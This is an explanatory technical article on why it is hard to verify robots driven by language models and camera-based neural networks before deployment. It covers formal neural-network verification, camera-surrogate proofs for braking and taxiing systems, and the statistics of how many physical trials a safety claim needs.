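# Limits of verifying a whole robot before deployment when it relies on language models and image analysis

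## Robots run by language models and cameras, and what verifying the whole system means

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language and navigate by camera. When someone says "put the mugs in the sink", the robot interprets the instruction, finds the mugs in its camera images and moves its arm. Large neural networks do most of this work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets these parameters from examples, so engineers do not write the network's rules by hand. One kind of neural network, the language model, learns from text and can turn an instruction into a plan, computer code or an answer.

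People want to know that a robot is safe before they put it near a child or a stove. To find out, engineers usually write down the safety requirements and then show in advance that the machine meets them. This is often impractical for a complete robot that runs on language models and image analysis, partly because of how these robots work.

### Three designs

In the earliest of these robots, the language model only put skills in order and did not control the motors directly. A skill is a motion that the model can call by name, such as "grasp" or "open drawer", and engineers supplied a library of them. SayCan, a system from 2022, is the usual example. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it combined the language model's rating of which skill suited the instruction with a learned estimate of whether that skill would succeed from where the robot stood. Such a robot cannot do a task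 that needs a skill outside the library.

*MoMaStage* (2026) is a current version of this design, in which a language model plans indoor tasks for a two-armed mobile robot. It separates planning from movement because language models can propose sensible actions but do not reliably control individual joints unless trained on robot movements. The size of such a system depends largely on how many skills it has, and the skill libraries are small. One planner in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) has four skills (pick, place, pull and push), and *Agentic World Action Models* (2026) lists 23 for a two-armed robot. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026), five basic motions completed 423 of 520 simulated pick-and-place trials, compared with 415 for the full library. This design should appeal to safety engineers because they can at least list the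 skills and test each one.

In a second approach, the language model writes a program for the task and the robot runs it. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested 12 models this way, including open models with 20, 120 and 235 billion parameters. The models did well when they could call functions that people had prepared, and worse when they had to build the same behaviour from low-level commands. Seven of the paper's authors wrote and debugged programs for the same tasks by hand and averaged 88.5% success, which no model matched on its first attempt. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), nine code-writing agents scored between 2.7% and 73.3% on 25 simulated tasks. *PyRUA-Dex* (2026) reports that such programs handle motion well but sustained contact poorly, because contact requires continuous control of force and slip.

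A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single network that takes in camera images and a worded instruction and outputs robot movements. It needs no skill library or program. A current example is *π0.7*, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. According to the accompanying paper, *π0.7* by Ai, Amin and colleagues, the model has about 5 billion parameters, with roughly 4 billion in the part that processes images and words and 860 million in an "action expert" that generates the movements. A second network of the same type can supply the next sub-step in words ("open the fridge door"), and an image generator adapted from a 14-billion-parameter model can supply a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards.

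VLAs are also getting bigger. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a movement generator to a model with 552 billion parameters, while a comparable recent system uses one with 2 billion. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*). The resulting policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, contains no hand-written instruction about children's hands.

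These designs overlap. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) had OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra output numerical robot movements itself, and also paired it with a VLA; the pair succeeded on 48% of one set of tasks. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the model decide for each task whether to steer the robot directly, write a program or train a new policy on the spot. This complicates verification because the program or policy that will move the arm may not exist until the instruction arrives.

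### What the terms mean

A specification is a requirement precise enough that one can decide whether a given behaviour meets it. "Stop the arm whenever a hand comes within 20 centimetres of it" comes much closer to this than "Be careful around children", which is too vague to qualify. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, from a programme on assuring robots and autonomous systems, defines verification as evaluating compliance with a specification, and validation as evaluating whether the specification is correct. In the example, verification means checking whether the arm stops when a hand comes within 20 centimetres. Validation means checking whether 20 centimetres is the right distance, and whether stopping is the right response when the robot is holding something heavy over a child.

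A component test examines one part by itself, such as the object detector on a set of labelled photographs or the grasping skill on a bench. System-level verification examines the complete robot in its surroundings. The University of York's *System-level verification* sets this objective: "Provide evidence that system-level behaviour satisfies the defined safety requirements." The main method it gives is testing, which means operating the robot, in the real world or in simulation, and observing what happens. The alternative is formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to establish that the requirement holds. York notes that engineers still need guidance on when and how to use formal verification.

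Either route yields a claim about some operating domain, meaning the places, conditions, people and tasks the claim covers. A robot can perform much worse outside that domain. The network ScaleVLA succeeds on 96.8% and 98.6% of trials in two sets of simulated table-top tasks that resemble its training. When Yu and colleagues changed the scenes or objects in those two sets without retraining the network, its average success fell to 45.1%, which was still the best result of any network they compared.

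The last term is the closed loop, in which a robot looks, acts, and looks again, and what it sees the second time depends on what it did. The basic set-up in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) is a simple example. The model receives camera images and the robot's state, gives one movement of the hand, and then receives new images. VLAs usually produce a short burst of movements from each look. On the simulated table-top tasks, ScaleVLA plans 16 steps and carries out eight before it plans again. On a real robot that had to plug in a charger, the median wait for a new burst was 384 milliseconds. A hand moving at one metre per second would cover about 38 centimetres in that time.

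### "Clear the table"

Suppose the owner of a home robot with one arm and several cameras tells it to clear the table. The table has plates, glasses and cups on it, and one of the cups holds cleaning fluid. A child is in the room and may reach in at any moment.

What would it take to verify this robot completely? Li and colleagues give the standard notation. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which includes the positions of the arm, the cups and the child. The cameras turn that state into an observation $o_t$. The policy then draws an action $a_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the observations so far and on the instruction $l$:

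$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

The action and the surroundings together produce the next state, and the cycle repeats. Write $H$ for the set of harmful states, $e$ for everything about the scene that the robot does not control (the lighting, the crockery, what the child does and when), and $\omega$ for the random choices that the model makes along the way. Full verification then demands

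$$s_t(s_0, e, l, \omega) \notin H \quad \text{for every } s_0,\ e,\ l,\ \omega \text{ and } t.$$

In words: from every starting state, in every scene, for every instruction and every random choice of the model, no harmful outcome ever occurs.

Each "every" makes verification harder. The scenes alone are too many to test one at a time. With six objects on the table and only 100 possible positions for each, there are a trillion layouts, and at one second per layout a tester would need almost 32,000 years. Changes in lighting or a child coming in would add more cases. The instructions are open-ended too, because the owner might say "tidy up", "get rid of all this" or "clear the table but leave my drink". The random choices matter because many VLAs, including π0.7 and ScaleVLA, generate each burst of movement from random noise, so identical images and words can lead to different motions. Somebody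 also has to write the list that $H$ stands for.

A mathematical proof could in principle cover all the cases at once. Engineers can also require a dangerous failure rate (the expected number of failures that could injure someone, per task or per hour) below an agreed figure, rather than no harm ever. This is more realistic, but someone then has to estimate how often each kind of scene and instruction will come up. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that open-ended use makes exhaustive specification, testing and offline validation infeasible. This helps its case, since it is a position paper in favour of separate protective layers, but the arithmetic in the table supports the same conclusion.

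### Why good parts are not enough

Verifying a robot's parts separately does not verify the whole system. Even if the detector locates cups correctly in 99% of test photographs, and the grasping skill succeeds 99% of the time when it receives a cup's exact position, the two together may be much less reliable.

If the detector places a cup of cleaning fluid two centimetres too far to the left, the hand reaches for the wrong spot and a finger pushes the cup partly behind a jug. The next image shows half a cup with a gripper in front of it, which is unlike anything in the test photographs. The new estimate is off by five centimetres, so the next reach is worse. Within a few cycles, the robot's own errors have produced a situation that no component test included. The grasping score no longer applies either, because the grasping test used exact positions, which the robot never has.

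Multiplying the success rates of a robot's components does not give a reliable success rate for the whole system, because errors in a closed loop are not independent. If they were, a detector, a planner and a skill that are each right 99% of the time would all be right throughout fifty decisions in only about 22% of runs. In a closed loop, one bad estimate can spoil the next ten, but a fresh image may also reveal a miss and let the robot try again. The true figure could therefore be well above or well below 22%, and the component scores are not enough to determine which. Those scores come from photographs that a tester selected, whereas the images in use depend on the robot's own movements.

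Experiments show that a good result for planning under ideal conditions reveals little about the robot as a whole. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on 391 simulated robot tasks. With full access to the simulator's internal state and unlimited restarts, it solved 77%. With only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no restarts, it solved 30% of the same tasks. Perfect object detection did not close the gap. Restarts helped more than knowing the objects' exact positions, and at the stages that needed precision, exact positions alone did not help at all. The tasks were deliberately hard, and the scores measure success rather than injuries, so they are not direct evidence of how dangerous the model would be in a kitchen.

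In most of those tests, the simulation paused while the model worked out its next move. Outside a simulation, a child could reach across the table during that time. The team also ran 54 tasks without the pause, and Astra's successes dropped from 23 to 17, while those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4.

Adding a part can even make a system perform worse. Fu and colleagues showed their code-writing models error messages and printed output after each attempt, and the models succeeded more often. When the current camera image was added, they succeeded less often than with text alone. The visual information helped only when a separate model first described the image in words. Fu and colleagues suspect that models are rarely trained on code and pictures of physical work together. Testing the camera and the model separately would not have revealed the drop.

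A robot can be dangerous even when every part works perfectly. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the grasping skill earns its reward when the robot successfully grasps the object. By that standard, a firm grip on an open cup of cleaning fluid would count as a full success. If the detector correctly identified the cup and the planner correctly chose to take it to the sink, the arm could still swing it past a child's face while every component test passed. The danger depends on what the cup contains and who is nearby, and no part's requirements covered either.

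### What verification needs

To verify the table-clearing robot as a whole, then, someone would need the following:

1. A specification that says what counts as harm precisely enough to decide every case, although the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds it unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car.
2. A model of what the camera will see in each possible state of the room, including glare, shadows and a small hand half hidden behind a jug.
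3. A network that mathematical tools can analyse, which today's proof methods manage only for networks far smaller than the ones in these robots.
4. Enough trials, wherever proof is out of reach, for rare injuries to have a fair chance of showing up.
5. A system that stays the same afterwards, because retraining the network or fitting a new gripper produces a robot that nobody has tested.

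## Formal proof: how far it reaches for a system steered by camera images

Programs called neural-network verifiers produce proofs about neural networks. An engineer gives the verifier a trained network, a set of inputs and a forbidden output. The verifier either proves that no input in the set produces that output, finds a counterexample (an input that does), or runs out of time without an answer.

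A set such as "every position of the hand above the table" contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier cannot test them one at a time. Instead, it passes the whole set through the network at once and computes a range that must contain every output.

### A verifier at work on three neurons

Suppose a tiny network sets the speed of a robot's hand as it lines up with a cup. The input $x$ is the hand's sideways distance from the cup, from $-1$ on the far left to $1$ on the far right. Two neurons each pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero:

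$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x).$$

A third neuron adds them to give the speed, $y = h_1 + h_2$. The requirement is that the speed never reaches 1.5.

The simplest method is bound propagation, which carries a lowest and a highest value through the network. Since $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum, the speed, lies between 0 and 2. This does not prove that the speed stays within the limit of 1.5. But the network never produces a speed of 2, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ would both have to equal 1, and the hand would have to be on the far right and the far left at the same time. Bound propagation does not rule this out because it treats the two neurons separately.

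Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the inputs and bounding each part. When $x$ is between $-1$ and 0, $h_1$ is zero and $h_2$ is at most 1, so the speed is at most 1. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is zero and $h_1$ is at most 1, so the speed is again at most 1. The speed therefore stays below the limit of 1.5 for every position of the hand. If the limit had been 0.9, the verifier would have found a counterexample, such as $x = 1$, where the speed is 1.

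The best tools also carry sloping lines through the network rather than fixed numbers. Over this range, $h_1$ never rises above the line $(1+x)/2$, and $h_2$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two gives

$$y \le \frac{1+x}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1,$$

which proves the requirement without any splitting. In larger networks the lines fit less well and the slack builds up from layer to layer, so the tools have to split after all. Every neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there would be about $10^{90}$ combinations. In practice many neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small set of inputs, and a good bound can settle a huge number of combinations together.

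### What the tools solved in 2025

The developers of these tools have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for 25 groups of problems. These three groups give an idea of the range:

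| Network | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 (139 proofs, 47 counterexamples) |
| Vision transformers labelling small pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 (all proofs) |
| VGG16 labelling photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 (17 proofs, 1 counterexample) |

The collision network takes five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft and advises one of them how to turn. Three tools solved all 186 of its verification problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and some never finished.

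The other two rows show that the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved every VGG16 problem and only 62.5% of the transformer ones. One reason is that the problems allow different changes to the image. Some VGG16 problems allow a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Every transformer problem allows all 3,072 input values to shift by up to 1/255 of the full brightness range. The 62.5% also covers only the harder transformer problems, because their designers had removed those that a basic method could prove and those for which a standard attack found a counterexample. Transformers also contain more operations that are hard to verify, even though the designers had cut the two in the competition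 down to two or three layers to make verification easier.

Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. The competition tests for these with a group of 50 problems, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample. The tool NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples.

Rounding also causes problems, because a proof usually treats numbers as exact, whereas a computer rounds them. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the requirement on one machine and satisfied it on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe stricter checks for the following year, with one fixed software set-up for replaying each counterexample. They note that results in borderline cases can still change with the numerical details. A robot's engineer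 therefore needs some margin between the proved limit and the dangerous one.

### Why a proof about pixels is not a proof about safety

Most of the image problems in the competition require a proof that the network's label for one picture stays the same when any of its pixels change slightly. This resistance helps against electronic noise or deliberate tampering, but it is only weak evidence that a robot won't hurt anyone.

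Each proof covers only images that differ very slightly from one picture. Thousands of pixels change by far more than 1/255 when a child reaches across the table, someone switches on a lamp or the robot moves its own arm. Of the competition problems, the MetaRoom set most resembles a home robot's work. Its networks have to name an object correctly while a camera indoors shifts or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems. But the turns are on the order of a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, and the shifts are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a camera on an arm moving at one metre per second covers in ten microseconds.

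A proof that small changes to a picture don't change its label doesn't show that the label is correct. The two vision transformers in the competition label only about 60% of unaltered test pictures correctly.

A pixel proof also covers only one image at a time, so it does not rule out errors that build up in a closed loop. The system can correctly label an object "cup" and still not detect the cleaning fluid inside it.

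The same is true of the robot's language processing. The safeNLP problems concern two small networks that sort sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a box around the numbers for several rewordings of the same sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 433 and finding counterexamples to 647. So in most of the boxes the network sorted some point wrongly, although such a point need not correspond to any sentence a person could say. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so for an instruction like "clear the table but leave my drink", it leaves out most of what the robot has to understand.

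### Replacing the camera with a network

To prove something about the whole closed loop, a verifier needs a model of what the camera will see. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) explain in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that this is hard because the set of all images that show a car five metres ahead depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, and nobody knows how to define that set mathematically.

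Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, got round this problem by training a second network to replace the camera. Their example was a small aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a wing-mounted camera and a network called TaxiNet. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centre line and the error in its heading. The team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to tell them from the training images. The finished generator takes the two state values and two extra numbers, called latent variables, and produces a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. The latent variables represent everything else that can vary in the image, such as how much of a painted dash is in view.

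Such a generator is a perception surrogate. Joining it to the steering network creates one larger network that takes four numbers and outputs a steering command. The 128 pixels are now values inside this network rather than inputs to it. This helps a lot because verifiers work far better with few inputs than with many. The 2025 competition included 21 similarly built problems, with five inputs and generated pictures of a car, on networks of up to 68 million parameters. Three tools solved all of them.

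Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the range of steering commands that could result from any state in it and any image the GAN could produce. From this they worked out which cells the aircraft might enter next, and repeated the calculation. They proved that the aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts within a large region of states. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The GAN imitated images from a flight simulator rather than a real camera.

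In symbols, one step of the loop with a generated camera is

$$x_{k+1} = D\big(x_k,\ C(\hat P(x_k, z_k))\big).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $z_k$ holds the latent variables, $\hat P$ is the generated camera, $C$ is the controller that turns the image into a command, and $D$ is the physics that turns the command into the next state. The verifier looks for the set of all states the system could reach from a starting cell. If that set does not overlap the unsafe region, every state in the cell is safe.

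In practice the calculated set is larger than the true one, and it grows. Katz and colleagues' method first bounds the steering command, then combines it with every state in the cell, including states that would never have led to that command. Treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately in the small example causes the same loss. The method then rounds the result outwards to whole cells at every step. After enough steps, the set may include unsafe states that the aircraft would never reach. Cai and colleagues reduced both errors by joining the physics to the networks and by treating several steps of the loop as one long network. On the runway problem, the old method's final set was 175% larger than theirs.

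### The emergency-braking study

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car with a front camera has to stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. Their method left 38% of the starting cells undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) resolved the remaining cells in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*.

The state is the distance to the obstacle (0 to 60 metres) and the car's speed (0 to 30 metres per second). A 100 by 100 grid divides the possible states into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels. Another takes that estimate and the car's true speed and sets the braking level 20 times a second. A cell counts as verified only if the car stops before the distance reaches zero for every state in the cell and every image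 the generated camera can produce.

The procedure starts with simulation, which takes the least computation. It runs thousands of random starts in each cell and marks the whole cell as falsified if any of them ends in a confirmed crash. For the remaining cells, it calculates step by step which states the car could reach. Where the bounds are too loose, it tightens them and splits the cell into smaller pieces. If this also fails, it works backwards from a crash, calculating which states could still lead to a collision in the time left, and tries to show that the car cannot be in any of them. In the grey version of the problem, the backward step accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 verified cells.

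| Version and method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, 2024 method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, 2026 method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, which was an Nvidia H100 in the 2026 study by Akinwande and colleagues. Cai and colleagues did not specify their hardware, so their 374 hours are not directly comparable. Akinwande's team settled over 80% of the grey grid in 160 GPU-hours, but the remaining, more difficult cells took about 880 more. In the colour version, the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. They expect the full colour grid to take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the pattern from the grey version holds.

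The proof takes a lot of computing even though the car can only brake, the road is empty, and the object ahead does not move. The images are also tiny, and the controller receives the speed directly instead of estimating it from them.

### Most of the falsified cells were hopeless

About 35% of the grey grid is falsified, but the controller does not cause most of these failures. The grid includes starts from which no driver could stop, such as 30 metres per second with half a metre to go.

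Akinwande and colleagues do not separate these cases, but the constants in their appendix make it possible to count them. The unsafe set is every state with a distance of zero or less. The car slows by 2.53 metres per second squared without braking, and full braking adds another 5.40, which makes 7.93 in total. The shortest stopping distance from a speed $v$ is then

$$d_{\text{stop}}(v) \approx \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7.93} + 0.025\,v.$$

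The second term accounts for the model updating the speed only 20 times a second. At 30 metres per second, the result is about 57.5 metres, almost the full length of the grid.

On this basis, 3,319 of the 10,000 cells contain at least one state from which even full braking ends in a crash. No method could verify such a cell, and the grey study left no cell unresolved, so all 3,319 must be among its 3,464 falsified cells. In 3,124 of the 3,319, a crash is unavoidable from every state. The other 195 also contain states from which the controller could have avoided a crash, and the total count is not enough to tell whether it failed from those too.

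In the remaining 145 cells, full braking from the start would always have stopped the car, but the system crashed at least once. An engineer should look at these cells first, because in them the controller braked too late or too gently, perhaps because it misread the distance. The controller's clear failures therefore make up about 1.5% of the grid rather than 35%. Neither figure is an accident rate, because nobody has said how often a car would be in each cell.

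The table-clearing robot would raise the same issue. If the child's hand is already a centimetre from a fast-moving arm, no controller can prevent contact. A proof that covers only some starting states helps only if the robot starts in one of them. The fix is to keep the robot out of the unsafe states, for example by having it move slowly whenever a child is in the room.

### Attention costs more to verify

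For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the network that reads distances from colour images. The original network used attention, in which each part of an image draws on the other parts, with weights that depend on the image itself. The replacement is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. A convolution is easy to bound because it multiplies the input by fixed numbers, whereas attention multiplies uncertain quantities by other uncertain quantities, so the bounds quickly become loose. The team calls efficient bounds for attention an open problem.

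To measure the difference, they gave three versions of the distance reader roughly 10 GPU-hours each on the same region of the grid:

| Distance reader | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 38 cm |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 38 cm |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 17 cm |

Fewer than half as many cells could be verified for a network with attention as for one of about the same size and accuracy without it. Verifying the original network took nearly an hour of computing per cell, compared with about five minutes for the convolutional one. But the original network was by far the best at reading distances. An engineer who wants a proof may therefore have to install a network that reads distances less accurately, and it is not obvious that this makes the car safer.

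This matters for robots that run on language models, because language models and VLAs are built mostly from attention layers. π0.7, with about 5 billion parameters, is roughly 2,900 times the size of the original distance reader and 36 times the size of VGG16. Multiplying the GPU-hours by either ratio would not give a meaningful estimate, because the results for VGG16 and the vision transformers show that GPU-hours depend only weakly on size, and no experiment here involved anything close to a full VLA in a closed loop.

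The number of variables is a separate obstacle. The braking problem has two, but the positions of six objects on a table take twelve, and a grid with 100 divisions for each would have $10^{24}$ cells. A smarter method need not use a uniform grid, but it would have to avoid almost all of that work. Clearing a table also needs a longer safety requirement than braking, which needs only one line.

### Will better tools solve this?

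A verification researcher could reasonably object that these limits keep moving. Cai and colleagues report that networks in the 2023 edition of a separate competition for closed-loop systems generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers. A year later, their paper analysed camera-based loops with convolutional and attention layers, but left 38% of the grey braking grid unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues have now resolved that 38%, and they needed less than 10 GPU-hours for the 2,669 cells that the older method could verify. More people are also working on the problem. Eight teams submitted tools to VNN-COMP in 2025, and eleven did in 2026.

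The networks that stand in for the camera have also become smaller and more accurate. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model, a learned model that predicts what the car's camera will see. The GAN had 3.86 million parameters, and its verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 GPU. The world model has about 29,000 parameters, trains in half a minute and matches the test images more closely. Part of the progress therefore came from designing networks that a verifier could handle, not only from faster verifiers.

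It would be unwise to treat any particular network size as a permanent limit on what can be proved. This objection to a fixed limit is much weaker for a robot that already exists, because its makers chose a large attention-based network for its performance and are unlikely to replace it with one that is easier to verify. Some engineers therefore verify only a small safety layer around the large network.

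Even a perfect verifier would prove properties only of the generated camera. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces." Their team and the two before it could only measure how similar the generated and real images look. Katz and colleagues, for instance, calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image that their generator could make. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables, because values near the edges produced strange artefacts. This was sensible, but it also changed the set of images that the proof covers.

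The braking study resolved every cell of its grid only with the less realistic of its two camera models, the grey GAN. With the colour world model, 18% of the grid remained unresolved. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the GAN scored 0.449 and the world model 0.823. The GAN gets the overall brightness right but loses the structure of the scene. Cai and colleagues did not publish the images they trained the GAN on, so some of the gap in scores may come from a difference between the scenes.

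The world model has one clear advantage. Its latent variable is a physical quantity, the height of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead, so it is clear which conditions the guarantee covers. Those conditions are few, with no rain, no dirt on the lens and no second car, and all the training images came from one town in a driving simulator. If a generated camera for the kitchen missed some view of the child's hand, the proof would still succeed but would not cover that view.

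This problem affects counterexamples less. When the verifier finds a distance, speed and sun height at which the simulated car crashes, an engineer can recreate those conditions with a real camera and check whether the braking also fails there.

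## Physical trials: how many runs a safety claim needs

In a physical trial, the robot views a real table through its own cameras, so engineers don't need to generate camera images. They set the table, give the instruction, watch what happens and start again. If no run ends in a dangerous failure, they can calculate how high the rate of such failures could still be.

Suppose every run has the same probability $p$ of a dangerous failure, and no run affects another. A single run is then clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, engineers rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean series less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

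$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is a 95% confidence bound, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to $-3$. For a failure rate per hour, the same reasoning gives a bound of about $3/t$ after $t$ hours without a failure.

Ten runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 26%. A robot that injured someone in one task out of five would complete ten runs without injuring anyone about 11% of the time. The table shows how quickly the required testing grows, assuming one robot works day and night and each run takes five minutes.

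| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 dangerous failure in 10 tasks | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| At most 1 in 100 tasks | 299 | 25 hours |
| At most 1 in 1,000 tasks | 2,995 | 10 days |
| At most 1 in 100,000 tasks | about 300,000 | 25,000 hours (2.9 years) |
| At most 1 per million hours | about 36 million | 3 million hours (342 years) |

A hundred robots would cut the 2.9 years to about ten days and the 342 years to 3.4 years. These times exclude resetting the table between runs and assume no dangerous failures. One dangerous failure raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so supporting the claim of one in 100,000 would then take about 474,000 runs.

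The targets in the last two rows are reasonable. If a million homes each had the robot clear the table once a day, one dangerous failure in 100,000 tasks would mean ten a day in total. If each home used the robot for an hour a day, one failure per million hours would still mean one a day.

### The case against testing for very low rates

Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, made the classic argument against relying on tests in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the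 wait would still be 114 years.

According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the most often quoted requirement for very high reliability is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, for civil aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

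Testing also makes a system better, because each failure reveals a fault to fix, but the improvement slows as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

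Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in such data. For one program from an earlier experiment, they calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft-like target, and that finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

Repairs also undermine the count of clean runs, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the system for a long time afterwards. The problem is worse for a robot that runs on a large neural network, since engineers often fix a bad behaviour by retraining. Retraining can change parameters throughout the network and affect behaviours unrelated to the failure, so strictly the count has to restart from zero.

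A robot could also have two separately developed controllers, so that one can take over when the other fails. If each failed in one task out of 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same task only once in a million. Both papers reject the assumption of independence. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which a second version helped much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. An image of a small hand half hidden behind a jug would probably be hard for both controllers.

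Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record means for someone who starts with no opinion about the system. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

For someone who had no good reason to trust the system before the test, 1,000 hours without a failure give even odds of another 1,000. To have even odds of a million failure-free hours, they would need to have seen a million already. Anyone claiming more needs good reasons to trust the system before the test begins.

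These papers are about conventional software, but the same arithmetic applies to a neural network because the statistics treat the program as a black box and use only its record of failures. It is also no longer very controversial among safety engineers that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with statistical tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges this.

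### The same calculation for cars

A better-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far these cars would have to drive before their safety could be compared with that of human drivers in the United States. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour.

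| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occurs during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

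The first row uses the same formula used for the table-clearing robot. The second takes about 32 times as many miles because estimating the rate to within 20% requires more than a handful of events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that about 96 deaths would have to occur during the test.

Waymo counts 170.7 million miles without a human driver through the end of 2025. That is more than enough for the injury figures in the first two rows, but less than two-thirds of the 275 million miles needed for the fatality figure. Waymo drove those miles in its passenger service, so they could not have served as evidence before deployment.

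### What robot laboratories do now

Laboratories that test robot arms run far fewer trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical range at about 10 to 60 per setting. The number is limited because someone has to reset the scene after every trial and large networks are slow to produce each movement. Even 50 trials without a dangerous failure would not rule out a rate of such failures as high as 5.8%.

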